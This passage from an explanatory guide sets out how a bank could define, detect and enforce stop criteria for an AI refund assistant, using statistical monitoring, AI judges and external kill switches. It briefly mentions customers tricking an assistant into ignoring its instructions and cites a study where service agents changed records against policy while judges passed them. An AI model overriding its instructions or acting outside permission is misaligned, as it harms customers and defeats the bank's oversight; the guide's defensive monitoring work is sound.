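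An unapproved change is another reason to stop before any harm appears, because the bank's test results no longer describe the system that is running. Hsu and colleagues propose giving each agent a list of changes that cancel its approval. The list would ordinarily include a new use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and a change to the model or surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour. They also allow for changes that need only partial retesting and changes that have no effect. These exceptions matter because a bank that halted its assistant for every spelling correction would soon stop using the criterion.

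### The parts of a complete criterion

"Stop the assistant if refunds look too high" is a sentiment, and two managers could read it differently on the same night. A complete version might read:

> If the assistant pays more than £3,000 in refunds in any 60 minutes, the payment system withdraws the assistant's refund tool. The assistant keeps answering questions, and staff decide on refunds. The assistant gets the tool back when staff have checked 50 refunds from that hour and the accountable owner has approved the restart.

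The signal is the total refunded, the limit is £3,000 and the time window is 60 minutes. The scope of the halt is the refund tool. The payment system carries out the halt, staff are the fallback, and the last sentence sets the condition for restart. If the bank leaves out the window, the £3,000 limit could apply to an hour's refunds or a month's. If it leaves out the fallback, nobody will want to order the halt.

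Banks are probably most likely to forget the restart condition. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty legal and other instruments for governing AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Without a written condition, the bank will have to decide whether to restart while a growing backlog adds pressure to do so.

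Naming who acts matters just as much. Perez used two language models to code reports of harm from a public database of AI incidents, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop had been possible and the harm was informational, economic or societal, the problem was mostly that someone could have intervened in practice but no one had clear authority to do so. The 80% figure shouldn't be applied to banks, since harms that someone stops quickly may never reach such a database. The finding about authority is more useful here, because a bank's refund errors are economic harms and its false answers are informational ones.

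Giving everyone the power to stop a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes a man who fell on a Boston-area escalator in February 2026 and became caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. A bank can let any member of staff halt its assistant, but it should also name the person on each shift responsible for doing so.

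Perez also considers whose knowledge counts, which banks could easily miss. Call-centre staff may hear from three customers that the assistant misquoted a fee, hours before any report shows it. If the stop criterion depends only on a dashboard figure, the staff who learn of the fault first have no way to act on it.

### How much to halt

A halt can cover one conversation, one action, one product or the whole workflow. Halting one conversation protects only that customer and is little more than a hand-off. It suits problems specific to that conversation, such as a bereavement the assistant is handling badly. If the customer has tricked the assistant into ignoring its instructions, halting that conversation isn't enough, because the same trick may work for someone else.

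The most useful partial stop for the refund assistant is for the bank to remove its refund tool but let it keep answering questions. Perez calls this kind of measure a soft stop, as opposed to a hard stop, which revokes the system's identity and all its authorisations. A soft stop is safe only if the remaining functions don't share the fault. If an outdated policy document caused the wrong refunds, the assistant is probably also quoting the outdated rule to customers, so the bank has to stop it from discussing that fee too.

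If a fault is tied to one product, the bank can halt only the work involving that product, such as everything to do with overdraft fees. It should stop the whole workflow when it doesn't know how far the fault extends or can't trust its records. A narrow halt can also have a deadline, so that it widens to the next level if staff haven't found the cause within, say, two hours.

A partial stop works only if the system can separate the part that halts from the rest. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access didn't return until 1 July. Similarly, a bank whose refund tool doesn't record the type of fee can't halt refunds for one type without halting them all.

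### Automatic or human-decided stops

Software should trigger the halt when the signal is clear and waiting is expensive. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* gives the usual reason, that agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene in practice. The refund assistant would be slower, handling about two requests a minute, and an attentive person could keep up for a while. But a fault at three in the morning could cost £12,000 if it took two hours to reach a manager, whereas a two-hour halt caused by a false alarm would delay about 240 requests, few of them urgent.

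A person should decide whether to halt the assistant when the signal needs interpretation. Complaints are the obvious example, because a newspaper story about bank fees can produce a cluster of them even when the assistant is working properly. An automatic halt would also let a handful of annoyed customers shut down the service by complaining together. The person may not respond, so a reasonable compromise is for the software to halt the affected part if the duty manager hasn't decided within 30 minutes.

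Hsu and colleagues conclude that a system that puts itself into a tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person to take over. They cite research showing that people who supervise a competent automated system become slow and disengaged. Their argument applies only to stopping. Even after an automatic halt, a person should decide when to restart the assistant, because software that restarts itself can keep repeating the fault overnight.

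### When stopping does more harm

The main objection to a long list of stop criteria is that every halt also harms someone. Perez notes that shutting down a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release the operators wanted to prevent. His examples don't include bank customers, but they could face a similar problem. Suppose a bank's assistant handles refunds, blocks lost cards and helps customers whose cards have been blocked by mistake. If the bank halts the whole assistant at midnight over a refund fault, a customer who has just lost her card can't block it, and a traveller whose card doesn't work can't pay for his hotel.

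This is a good reason to add a fifth rating to the inventory, for the harm done if each action is unavailable for an hour, a night or a week. Refunds can usually wait a night, but blocking a lost card can't, so card blocking should have its own criteria and fallback, and a fault in refunds shouldn't stop it. The bank should rate only the harm to customers, not its own costs, or the cost of overtime will start to look like a reason to keep a faulty system running.

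When a fault is modest, reducing the service can be better than halting it completely. If 2% of the assistant's outcomes are wrong, which is four times the tolerance, it makes between two and three errors an hour, costing the bank at most about £120 an hour in undeserved refunds. A full halt would make 119 customers an hour wait or go to staff. The bank would do better to restore staff approval. The assistant would still prepare each case, but a person would check every refund or refusal before it took effect. The bank could also lower the refund limit from £50 to £20, or send only the affected type of fee to staff.

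The same sums look different if the errors are refusals that fall on customers in debt, or if the fault continues for months. Perez writes that existing legal institutions are weak at stopping small harms before they add up. A bank can always argue that today's £120 doesn't justify a halt, so it should set the limit before the fault begins. Reduced service is also the wrong response when the assistant is disclosing customers' data, because every further conversation could disclose more, or when the logs have stopped, because the bank can't tell whether the reduced service is working.

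### Criteria for the example bank

The table lists eight criteria for the stage the bank hopes to reach, in which the assistant handles refunds without staff approval. All the limits and times are invented except the 0.5% tolerance, which is used throughout the example. Every restart requires the accountable owner's approval as well as the conditions in the last column. Card disputes would need their own list, and until the bank approves the assistant for disputes, any decision it makes on one counts as an action outside permission.

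| Signal and limit | Time window | What halts | Who or what acts | Fallback | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant reveals another customer's data, once | Immediate | Whole workflow | Software, or any member of staff | Staff | Staff have fixed the cause and found everyone affected |
| Assistant completes an action outside its permissions, once | Immediate | Whole workflow | Software | Staff | Permission check passes a new test |
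| Wrong outcomes exceed 0.5% in the check of finished cases | Past 7 days | Decisions without approval | Duty manager, within an hour | Staff approve each decision | New check is within tolerance |
| Wrong outcomes exceed 0.5% among bereaved customers or customers in debt, counted separately | Past 4 weeks | Decisions for that group | Duty manager, within an hour | Specialist staff | New check of that group is within tolerance |
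| Refunds exceed £3,000 | Any 60 minutes | Refund payments | Software | Staff decide refunds | Staff have checked 50 refunds from that hour |
| Five complaints about the same fee or statement | Any 24 hours | Decisions and statements about that fee | Duty manager; software after 30 minutes | Staff, and a fixed text about the fee | Staff have compared the assistant's answers with the current rule |
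| Logging fails, or nobody completes the daily check of cases | 5 minutes for logging; noon the next day for the check | Whole workflow | Software | Staff | Logging works, and staff have reviewed the gap |
| Model, instructions, tools or data differ from the approved version | Every 10 minutes | Whole workflow | Software | Last approved version, or staff | The changed version passes its tests |

The outdated fee document from earlier in the example shows why the third row matters. The last criterion wouldn't halt the assistant, because the document still matched the approved version even though the rule had changed outside the system. Complaints would be unlikely, and the extra refunds might not reach £3,000 an hour. Only the check of finished cases would reveal the fault, and only if the checkers used the new rules. The bank could close this gap by adding a ninth criterion that suspends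 decisions about a fee when its rule changes, until someone confirms that the assistant has the new version.

### Common defects

Many written stop criteria would never stop anything because nobody measures the signal. "Halt if customers are receiving unfair outcomes" has no effect unless someone checks outcomes against a standard on a known day. The example bank's list treats a missed check as a failed control because otherwise the easiest way to stay within the limit would be to stop checking.

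A firm can also write a stop criterion without knowing how to carry out the stop. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, 34% named kill-switch protocols as the area of AI risk in which their bank was least prepared. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* reaches its figure by adding the 38% who named reporting AI failures to regulators. The survey doesn't show that 72% of banks lack a kill switch, or even that 34% do, since a bank can have a kill switch and still be less prepared in that area than in others.

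A more tempting mistake is to set the limit after seeing the results. Suppose the first month's check finds wrong outcomes in 0.7% of cases, and the project team says that the 0.5% limit was always a rough figure and 1% would be more realistic. The team may be right, but if the bank raises the limit whenever the system crosses it, the limit will never stop the system. Hsu and colleagues require testers to set the minimum acceptable results before the tests begin. A bank can treat its stop criteria the same way by signing and dating them and applying any new limit only to later periods. If the limit was too strict, the accountable owner can raise it after the halt and record the reasons.

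The average error rate can be acceptable even when the assistant works badly for one group of customers. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 weekly requests concern the accounts of people who have died, and the assistant gets 40 of them wrong. It makes only 50 errors in the other 19,600. The overall error rate is 90 in 20,000, or 0.45%, which is within the tolerance, but bereaved families get a wrong outcome one time in ten. The assistant could also get every request about a rare type of fee wrong without changing the average much.

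The remedy is to count such groups separately, as the fourth row of the bank's table does. But small groups produce few cases to check, so evidence builds up slowly, which is why that row uses four weeks and not one. The bank also has to know who is in the group. A death usually leaves a marker on the account, but debt and illness often don't. Staff who read a sample of conversations may find people in difficulty whose accounts have no marker.

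## Setting limits and detecting a breach

The third criterion in the example bank's table halts decisions without approval when wrong outcomes exceed 0.5% in the past week's check. The bank can't review all 20,000 cases, so suppose staff review 400 chosen at random. If the assistant's true error rate is 0.5%, they will find 2 wrong outcomes on average, but in about a third of weeks they will find 3 or more by chance. Three in 400 is 0.75%, so the criterion, read literally, would stop an acceptable assistant in those weeks. The bank needs a limit that allows for chance and still catches a real fault.

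### False stops and late stops

If the bank expects m wrong outcomes in its sample, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding exactly k:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Suppose the bank halts the assistant when it finds 6 or more wrong outcomes in a week. With m = 2, the probability of finding 5 or fewer is about 98.3%, so the bank would halt the assistant by mistake in about 1.7% of weeks. If the true rate rises to 2%, m becomes 8 and the bank would halt the assistant in about 81% of weeks. The table gives the same calculation for other limits.

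| Halt at | Fires at a true rate of 0.5% (false stop) | Fires at 1% | Fires at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% of weeks | 76% | 99% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% | 96% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 37% | 90% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% | 81% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 5% | 55% |

A fault at 2% harms about 400 customers a week, and a weekly check can't prevent the first 400. With the limit at 6, the fault runs for 1.24 weeks on average (1 divided by 0.81) and harms about 490 people. With the limit at 5, it harms about 440, but the bank gets nearly three false stops a year instead of slightly less than one. The lower limit therefore spares about 50 people each time the assistant breaks in this way, but adds about two false stops a year. That is a poor trade if the assistant breaks once in five years, since each false stop sends a large volume of work back to staff. It looks better if the bank changes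 the assistant every month and often breaks something.

These false-stop figures apply to an assistant whose normal rate equals the tolerance. If its normal rate is half that, the limit of 6 causes a false stop in only about one week in 1,700. A bank whose assistant normally runs well below the tolerance can therefore set a tighter limit, but it has to know the normal rate first.

### Larger and targeted samples

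If staff reviewed 1,600 cases a week, they would expect 8 wrong outcomes with the true rate at the tolerance, and a limit of 15 would again cause a false stop in about 1.7% of weeks. It would catch a true rate of 2% almost every time. The gain is larger at a true rate of 1%, where the chance of a stop rises from 21% to 63%.

Reviewing the sample takes staff time, however. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that trained reviewers needed 24 to 36 minutes for each customer-service conversation and finished 10 to 15 a day. At that pace, 400 cases a week would occupy five to eight people, and 1,600 would need four times as many. A £30 fee refund probably takes less time to review than a phone call with speech-recognition errors, but the total time still grows in proportion to the sample.

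A bank can also look where it expects errors. Suppose 2,000 of the weekly cases involve unusual fees or long conversations, and these produce 60 of the 100 wrong outcomes that the tolerance allows (invented figures). If staff take 200 cases from this group and 200 from the other 18,000, they will find about 6 wrong outcomes a week, three times as many as before. The old limit of 6 would now fire in about 62% of weeks with nothing amiss, so the bank must weight each group by its true size:

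estimated rate = (2,000 ÷ 20,000) × rate in the difficult group + (18,000 ÷ 20,000) × rate in the rest.

That gives 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.22%, or 0.5%. The estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 400. If the bank instead takes 380 cases from the difficult group and 20 from the rest, the uncertainty nearly triples, because each error among those 20 then represents hundreds of customers.

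Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this kind of weighting on exam questions, grouping answers by the model's stated confidence. The models were often overconfident, but the estimates remained sound because the method used confidence only to form the groups. With 200 checked answers, sampling in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, against 4.6 when every group got the same number of checks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another way to find doubtful cases, using a detector that reads a language model's internal signals. Given one wrong and one right answer to a financial question, it ranks the wrong one as riskier about three times in four. This is accurate enough for choosing what to review, but the bank needs access to the model's internals, which a vendor may not provide.

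### Why checking more often causes more false stops

Checking the criterion's rolling seven-day count every day, rather than once a week, gives it more opportunities to reach the limit by chance. When the underlying rate is at the tolerance, a count checked daily newly reaches 6 about two and a half times a year, compared with slightly less than once for a count checked weekly. The increase would be larger if the windows did not overlap.

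A worse version is to test every morning whether the cumulative rate since launch is "significantly" above 0.5%. A test designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm achieves that only if the bank runs it once, on a sample size fixed beforehand. If the bank repeats it indefinitely as the data grows, a false alarm is certain eventually. Statisticians solved this problem for factories in the 1940s and 1950s, and their solutions also work well for finished refund cases.

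#### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's method weighs the evidence after every case. The bank picks an acceptable rate, p₀ = 0.5%, and a rate it wants to catch, p₁ = 2%. It then keeps a score that starts at zero:

- for a wrong outcome, add ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) = ln 4 = 1.386;
- for a correct one, add ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)) = −0.0152.

A wrong outcome changes the score far more than a correct one because it is four times as likely under the bad rate as under the good one, while a correct outcome is about equally likely under both. The bank also chooses α, the chance of a false stop that it will accept, and β, the chance of missing a bad assistant. It halts the assistant when the score reaches ln((1 − β) ÷ α) and clears it when the score falls to ln(β ÷ (1 − α)). With α at 1% and β at 10%, the limits are 4.50 and −2.29. Four wrong outcomes in the first 72 cases would halt the assistant, and it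 would be cleared if the first 151 cases were all correct.

This suits a single decision, such as whether a repaired assistant works, but in continuous monitoring it can be slow to detect a new fault. If the bank ignores the lower limit and keeps adding to the score, ten weeks at the tolerance will take it to about −33. A 2% fault that begins then will need about seven weeks to bring the score up to the stop limit, because the earlier good results have lowered it so far.

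#### Page's cumulative sum chart

E. S. Page's chart, published in 1954 and usually called CUSUM, removes the credit by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + points for this case).

The points are Wald's. Dividing them by 0.0152 gives whole numbers that staff can follow: add 91 for a wrong outcome and subtract 1 for a correct one. Suppose the example bank halts decisions without approval when the score reaches 320. A bad couple of days might go like this:

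| Reviewed cases | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | +91 | 91 |
| 60 correct | −60 | 31 |
| Wrong outcome | +91 | 122 |
| 10 correct | −10 | 112 |
| Wrong outcome | +91 | 203 |
| 25 correct | −25 | 178 |
| Wrong outcome | +91 | 269 |
| 15 correct | −15 | 254 |
| Wrong outcome | +91 | 345 (halt) |

The bank halts the assistant after 115 reviewed cases, or about two days, with 5 wrong outcomes. Under the weekly rule, the bank would halt it only at the end of the week, and only if there had been at least 6 wrong outcomes.

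To choose the limit, the bank calculates the average run length, which JMP's software manual *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of samples before the chart signals. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains that if checks are independent and each has the same chance of a false alarm, the average run length is 1 divided by that chance. The weekly limit of 6 therefore gives one false stop in about 60 weeks. This formula doesn't apply to a CUSUM score because each value depends on the last, so the bank needs a longer calculation or a simulation. A CUSUM limit of 320 gives one false stop in about 59 weeks, close enough to the weekly rule to compare the two fairly.

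| True rate of wrong outcomes | Average time to a stop, weekly limit of 6 | Average time to a stop, CUSUM limit of 320 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60 weeks (false stop) | 59 weeks (false stop) |
| 1% | 4.7 weeks | 4.3 weeks |
| 2% | 8.7 days | 6 days |
| 20% | 7 days | Under half a day |

These averages assume that staff review cases evenly through the week and that the fault starts just after a weekly check, with the CUSUM score at zero. The chart hardly helps at a 1% rate because the bank tuned it to 2%. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, gives the tuning rule for measurements that follow a bell curve: the bank subtracts from each reading half the shift it wants to detect. A chart tuned this way detects that shift faster than any other chart with the same run length between false alarms. A bank that cares most about slow deterioration can set p₁ to 1%,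 but it will then take longer to catch a large fault.

#### Tests that stay valid at every look

CUSUM controls how often false stops happen, but a chart that averages one in 59 weeks is still more likely than not to produce one within a year. Newer methods limit the chance of ever having a false stop, however often the bank looks. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses an approach known as testing by betting. The bank imagines a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the assistant is worse than the tolerance. Using the same two rates, a wrong outcome multiplies the gambler's money by 4 and a correct one multiplies it by 0.985. When the true rate is 0.5%, the game is fair, because 0.005 × 4 + 0.995 × 0.985 = 1. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning £1 into £100. In general,

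P(money ever reaches 1 ÷ α) ≤ α.

The bank halts the system when the gambler's money reaches £100, and it can check the total after every case. However, months of good results reduce the money to fractions of a penny, which is the same flaw as in Wald's running score. To avoid this, the bank can start a new £1 bet each week and keep the old ones going. With 52 bets in a year, the threshold for each must rise to £5,200 to keep the total chance of a false stop within 1%. A fault at 2% then takes a little under two weeks to detect on average, about twice as long as with CUSUM.

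Some changes in customers' requests are harmless, and a sensible test ignores them. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for warning only when a change significantly increases a risk the user has chosen, such as the error rate. Its tests allow the mix of cases to keep changing, which helps a bank because its customers' requests in January differ from those in July.

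CUSUM looks like the better choice for the refund assistant. A false stop brings back staff approval for a few days, which is tolerable once a year, and CUSUM prevents about a week of harm when the fault is real. A firm that has to shut down a whole service or notify a regulator each time a test fires has more reason to choose the test with the stronger guarantee.

### When the checkers make mistakes

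These calculations assume that the reviewer is always right, which is optimistic whether the reviewer is a person or a second AI model. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of wrong outcomes and correctly passes 99% of the others. In 10,000 cases with a true rate of 0.5%, the reviewer flags 40 of the 50 wrong outcomes and about 100 of the 9,950 correct ones. The measured rate is then 1.4%, almost three times the true rate, and about 71% of the flags are false.

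When the assistant is at the tolerance, the bank's weekly sample of 400 would now produce between 5 and 6 flags on average, so the limit of 6 would cause a false stop in about 48% of weeks. Raising the limit to 12 reduces that to about 1.2%, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a true rate of 2% in any week from 81% to 34%.

When the bank knows how often the reviewer errs, it can correct the reported rate:

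true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate).

Here the formula gives (1.395% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 0.5%. It is known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator and dates from 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this form, for failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to the share of correct answers and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about both the reviewer and the sample.

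That second source of uncertainty is the larger problem for a bank with a low tolerance. If the true false-flag rate is 0.8% but the bank believes it is 1%, the same flags mean a true error rate of 0.75%, which is 1.5 times the tolerance. To measure a false-flag rate near 1% to within 0.2 points, the bank needs about 9,500 correct cases that a reliable person has also checked. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human-checked cases narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points, but 10 points is twenty times this bank's tolerance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when the reviewer barely distinguishes right from wrong, because the formula's denominator approaches zero.

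Choi and colleagues worked out when using an AI reviewer takes less human effort than having people check a random sample directly. Under ideal conditions, it did so in only 6 of the 56 pairs of answering and reviewing models they tried on one set of exam questions, and in none on another. For the example, their formula implies that a bank would need more than three times as many human-checked cases to calibrate the reviewer as it would need to measure a 0.5% error rate equally well without one.

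The bank can also reduce false flags with less work by having an experienced person confirm each flag before it counts, since a normal week produces only about 6. If that person is always right, a limit of 5 confirmed errors gives a false alarm in about 2.4% of weeks and catches a 2% error rate in about 76%. This check doesn't find errors that the first reviewer missed. To estimate how many there are, the bank can plant cases with known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

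Careful reviewers also miss errors. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently label 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 flagged by both. A bank can have two people review part of its sample to find errors that one would miss, but this won't help if both rely on the same outdated fee document as the assistant.

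### How accurate AI judges are

An AI judge is a language model that reads a finished case and marks it as acceptable or not. It could in principle review all 20,000 cases every week, which would remove the sampling problem. AI judges do best on narrow questions when they are given the evidence. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a judge with human annotators on 522 summaries of customer-support cases, using an expert auditor's answers as the standard. The judge beat the annotators on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster. *Fin-RATE* (2026) combined several judges to mark answers about company filings, tuned the combination to agree with people, and reached 89% to 90% agreement.

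These figures are respectable, but 10% disagreement is twenty times the bank's tolerance. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can be tricked into helping with financial wrongdoing, reports a judge that was 93.6% accurate. The judge caught 91.5% of the successful tricks and had a false-positive rate of 4.2%, in a sample where it marked about half of the cases as successes. If a judge with the same rates checked refunds of which 0.5% were wrong, about nine in ten of its flags would be false.

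A judge can also be consistent and still wrong. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and retail service agents. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when shown the same conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the extreme example of a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first, which would be perfectly repeatable. So a vendor that advertises a consistent judge hasn't shown that the judge is accurate.

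In the worst failures in Im's study, the agent changed a record when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a booking that had to stand. Human annotators confirmed 11 such conversations. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, apparently because they ended politely and smoothly. A stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one. The benchmark specified whether a change was called for, but a bank knows this only where it can work it out from its own records, for example by checking whether the account was charged the fee at all.

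Singh and colleagues at Sprinklr, a customer-service software company, found a similar weakness in 242 telecoms and retail conversations. Their judges' scores were close to people's for how efficiently an agent handled a conversation, but much lower for the safety of irreversible actions. In telecoms, the human safety scores were four to six times as high, and the gap was smaller in retail. The comparison uses average scores for whole sets of conversations, so it doesn't show which cases the judges got wrong.

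Sometimes the judge detects an error but nothing happens. In one batch of 100 conversations, Zhang and colleagues found 23 distinct defects by human review, while the automatic gate meant to stop bad versions flagged none. In a later set of 220, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The correction formula is useless for a gate like this, because adjusting a count of zero doesn't make it informative. These results come from one company's ordering agent and a deliberately difficult set of conversations, so the rates won't carry over to a bank, but a bank could easily make the same mistake of leaving the judge's notes unconnected to the gate.

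The judge's criteria matter as much as its accuracy. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries, including banking. The agents reached the right result in 69% of runs, but four-fifths of those runs failed a check of the required steps. For instance, an agent might file a card dispute correctly but not tell the customer that she also had to confirm it in writing. An AI judge did part of the checking, so the exact share of failures is uncertain. The example bank would still be unwise to check only whether each dispute was filed.

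In Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues' *FrontierFinance* (2026), giving a judge detailed criteria for marking AI-built financial spreadsheets raised the correlation between its scores and experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still overrated the work. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating judges in high-risk financial uses against cases that people have rated, with periodic expert checks. None of these studies measured a judge on a bank's real customer decisions at an error rate near 0.5%. Until someone does, a bank should use fixed rules to check whatever can be calculated, use the judge to choose cases for review, and base the stop criterion on errors that people have confirmed.

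### Rare severe events

Random checks are a poor way to detect rare events that should never happen. If staff find no example of an event in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Suppose the example bank reviews 400 cases a week for a year, or 20,800 cases, and never sees the assistant disclose another customer's data. The true rate could still be about 3 in 20,800, which would be nearly three disclosures a week if the assistant handles 20,000 requests a week.

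The bank needs a signal that covers every case. For disclosures, software can check that the account in each reply belongs to the customer who is logged in. For forbidden payments, the bank can track blocked attempts, which happen more often than successful ones and rise for the same reasons. It can also run invented customers through the live workflow each day and try to make the system break the rule. It makes sense to use both methods, because the tests find only the failures that somebody thought of, and an absence of blocked attempts is not evidence of safety if the block has failed.

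### Small groups of customers

In the earlier example, 400 of the weekly requests concerned the accounts of people who had died. A 2% random sample includes only about 8 of these a week, or 32 in the four weeks that the criterion allows. One wrong outcome in 32 is about 3%, so a single error would trigger the criterion as written. Even if the true error rate were no higher than the tolerance, this would happen by chance in about 15% of four-week periods. Requiring at least two errors would reduce false alarms to about 1.2% of periods. That limit would detect the 10% error rate from the example about 83% of the time, but a 2% error rate only about 14% of the time.

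A small group needs as large a sample as the whole service, so the bank has to review 400 of this group's cases to judge it equally well. It could check 100 a week and decide every four weeks, which adds a quarter to the reviewers' work, or check them all and decide weekly. For groups with only 20 or 30 cases a week, even a complete review is slow. The bank can then look at how often staff overturn the assistant's decisions for that group, or whether the assistant refuses its members more often than other customers with the same fee. A difference in refusals may have an innocent explanation, so it's a reason to read the cases before ordering a halt. The bank can also test the assistant with invented customers, creating as many bereaved ones as it needs.

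### Complaints that arrive late

A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may discover it on her next statement and complain two weeks after that. Suppose a fault causes 300 wrong refusals a week, one customer in ten complains, and only a tenth of the complaints arrive within a week (all invented figures). The first week's refusals will eventually produce 30 complaints, but the bank will have received 3 by the end of that week. It can adjust for the delay if it knows how long complaints usually take:

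expected complaints = complaints received so far ÷ share that usually arrives by this point.

Dividing 3 by 0.1 gives the correct figure, 30. But the count could easily have been 1 or 6 by chance, which would have made the estimate 10 or 60. Insurers use a similar calculation to estimate claims that have been incurred but not yet reported. The bank also has to count complaints by the date of the decision. If it counts them by the date they arrive, it may halt a repaired assistant because of an earlier version's errors.

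The bank can use faster signals until complaints arrive. Customers who write again within two days, or ask for a person straight after a refusal, are probably unhappy with the answer. Within hours, the bank can see a sudden change in the share of requests refused. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) formalises the idea with an alarm that uses only the incoming cases, without waiting for the right answers, and controls the rate of false alarms. Such an alarm would miss the outdated fee document, though, because neither the incoming requests nor the assistant's decisions would look different.

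## Building the stop and the fallback

Once a signal crosses its limit, the bank needs a way to stop the assistant. It can do so at several points between the customer's message and the account system, and the point it chooses determines what keeps running.

### Where to cut the assistant off

The bank can change a routing setting to send newly arriving customers to staff or a web form. This takes seconds, but customers already talking to the assistant usually stay with it. Scheduled jobs, such as a nightly sweep of unanswered requests, also keep running because they don't come through the app.

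Withdrawing the agent's credentials, the login it uses for other systems, should stop all its tools, but there can be a delay because many systems check the login only at the start and then issue a token, a digital pass that works until it expires. If the refund assistant's tokens last an hour and a fault makes it pay £50 on every request, it could pay out another £6,000 after the bank withdraws its login. With five-minute tokens, it could pay out about £500. The model can also keep replying to customers without its tools and may promise refunds it can no longer make, so the bank should switch traffic away from it at the same time.

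The assistant needs its own login, because withdrawing one it shares with the mobile app would take down the app too. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that firms should know which credentials, tokens and network paths an agent can reach, and be able to revoke access to one system without affecting the others. That's good advice when the bank knows where the fault is, but the bank also needs a way to withdraw all of the assistant's access when it doesn't know.

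If the bank removes one permission, such as the right to make refunds, the assistant can still answer questions and pass cases to staff. The bank should remove the permission in the account system. If it only deletes the refund tool from the model's tool list, the assistant may still have another tool, such as one for adjusting balances, that can do the same thing.

A limit on rate or value lets the fault continue but caps its cost. If the bank limits the assistant to 20 refunds an hour of up to £20 each, it can lose no more than £400 an hour, or £24,000 over the 60-hour weekend that could otherwise have cost £357,000. The limit has to cover all customers together, because a limit per conversation doesn't cap the total loss when a fault affects every conversation.

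In ordinary software, an automatic circuit breaker trips when a connected system returns too many errors, then waits, lets a few requests through, and reconnects if they succeed. A wrong refund produces no error, so an ordinary breaker would never trip on one. If something else tripped it, it would reconnect as soon as a few refunds went through, even if they were wrong. The bank therefore has to connect the breaker to a measure such as the £3,000 hourly total, and set it to stay tripped until a person resets it.

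Returning to an earlier version keeps the service running and works well when a recent change caused the fault. The bank has to restore the model, instructions, data and tools together, because old instructions may not work with new tools. Returning to an earlier version wouldn't help with the outdated fee document, since every earlier version used the same document or an older one.

Whatever the bank uses, the stop must sit outside the AI system and work even if the system does not follow instructions. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling an agent to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools.

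### A refund caught halfway

Suppose the assistant decides to refund a customer £30. The software writes the request to the case record and queues it for the account system, which credits the money and sends back a confirmation. The software then closes the case and tells the customer. This process takes a few seconds, and the bank orders a halt partway through.

| When the halt comes | Customer's account | Case record | What staff should do |
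|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request enters the queue | Unchanged | Open, no request | Decide the case from the beginning |
| While the request is in the queue | Unchanged so far | Request, no result | Hold the request and check whether the refund is due |
| After the credit, before the confirmation | £30 higher | Request, no result | Find the credit in the account system; don't pay again |
| After the confirmation, before the message | £30 higher | Request and result, case open | Check the refund, close the case and tell the customer |

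The case record looks the same in the second and third rows, but the customer has her money only in the third. If staff assume the refund failed and pay it again, she could end up with £60.

A unique request number prevents this. The account system stores the number with each refund it makes. If the same number arrives again, the system returns the original result without paying again. The number should identify the fee being refunded, not the attempt to refund it, so that staff who retry from a different screen send the same number. The account system also has to save the number and the credit in a single step that either completes or has no effect. Otherwise, a crash between the two could leave a payment with no number. The system also has to keep the numbers for longer than any halt is likely to last. If it deletes them after a day, a request that someone resends on Monday could repeat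 Friday's payment.

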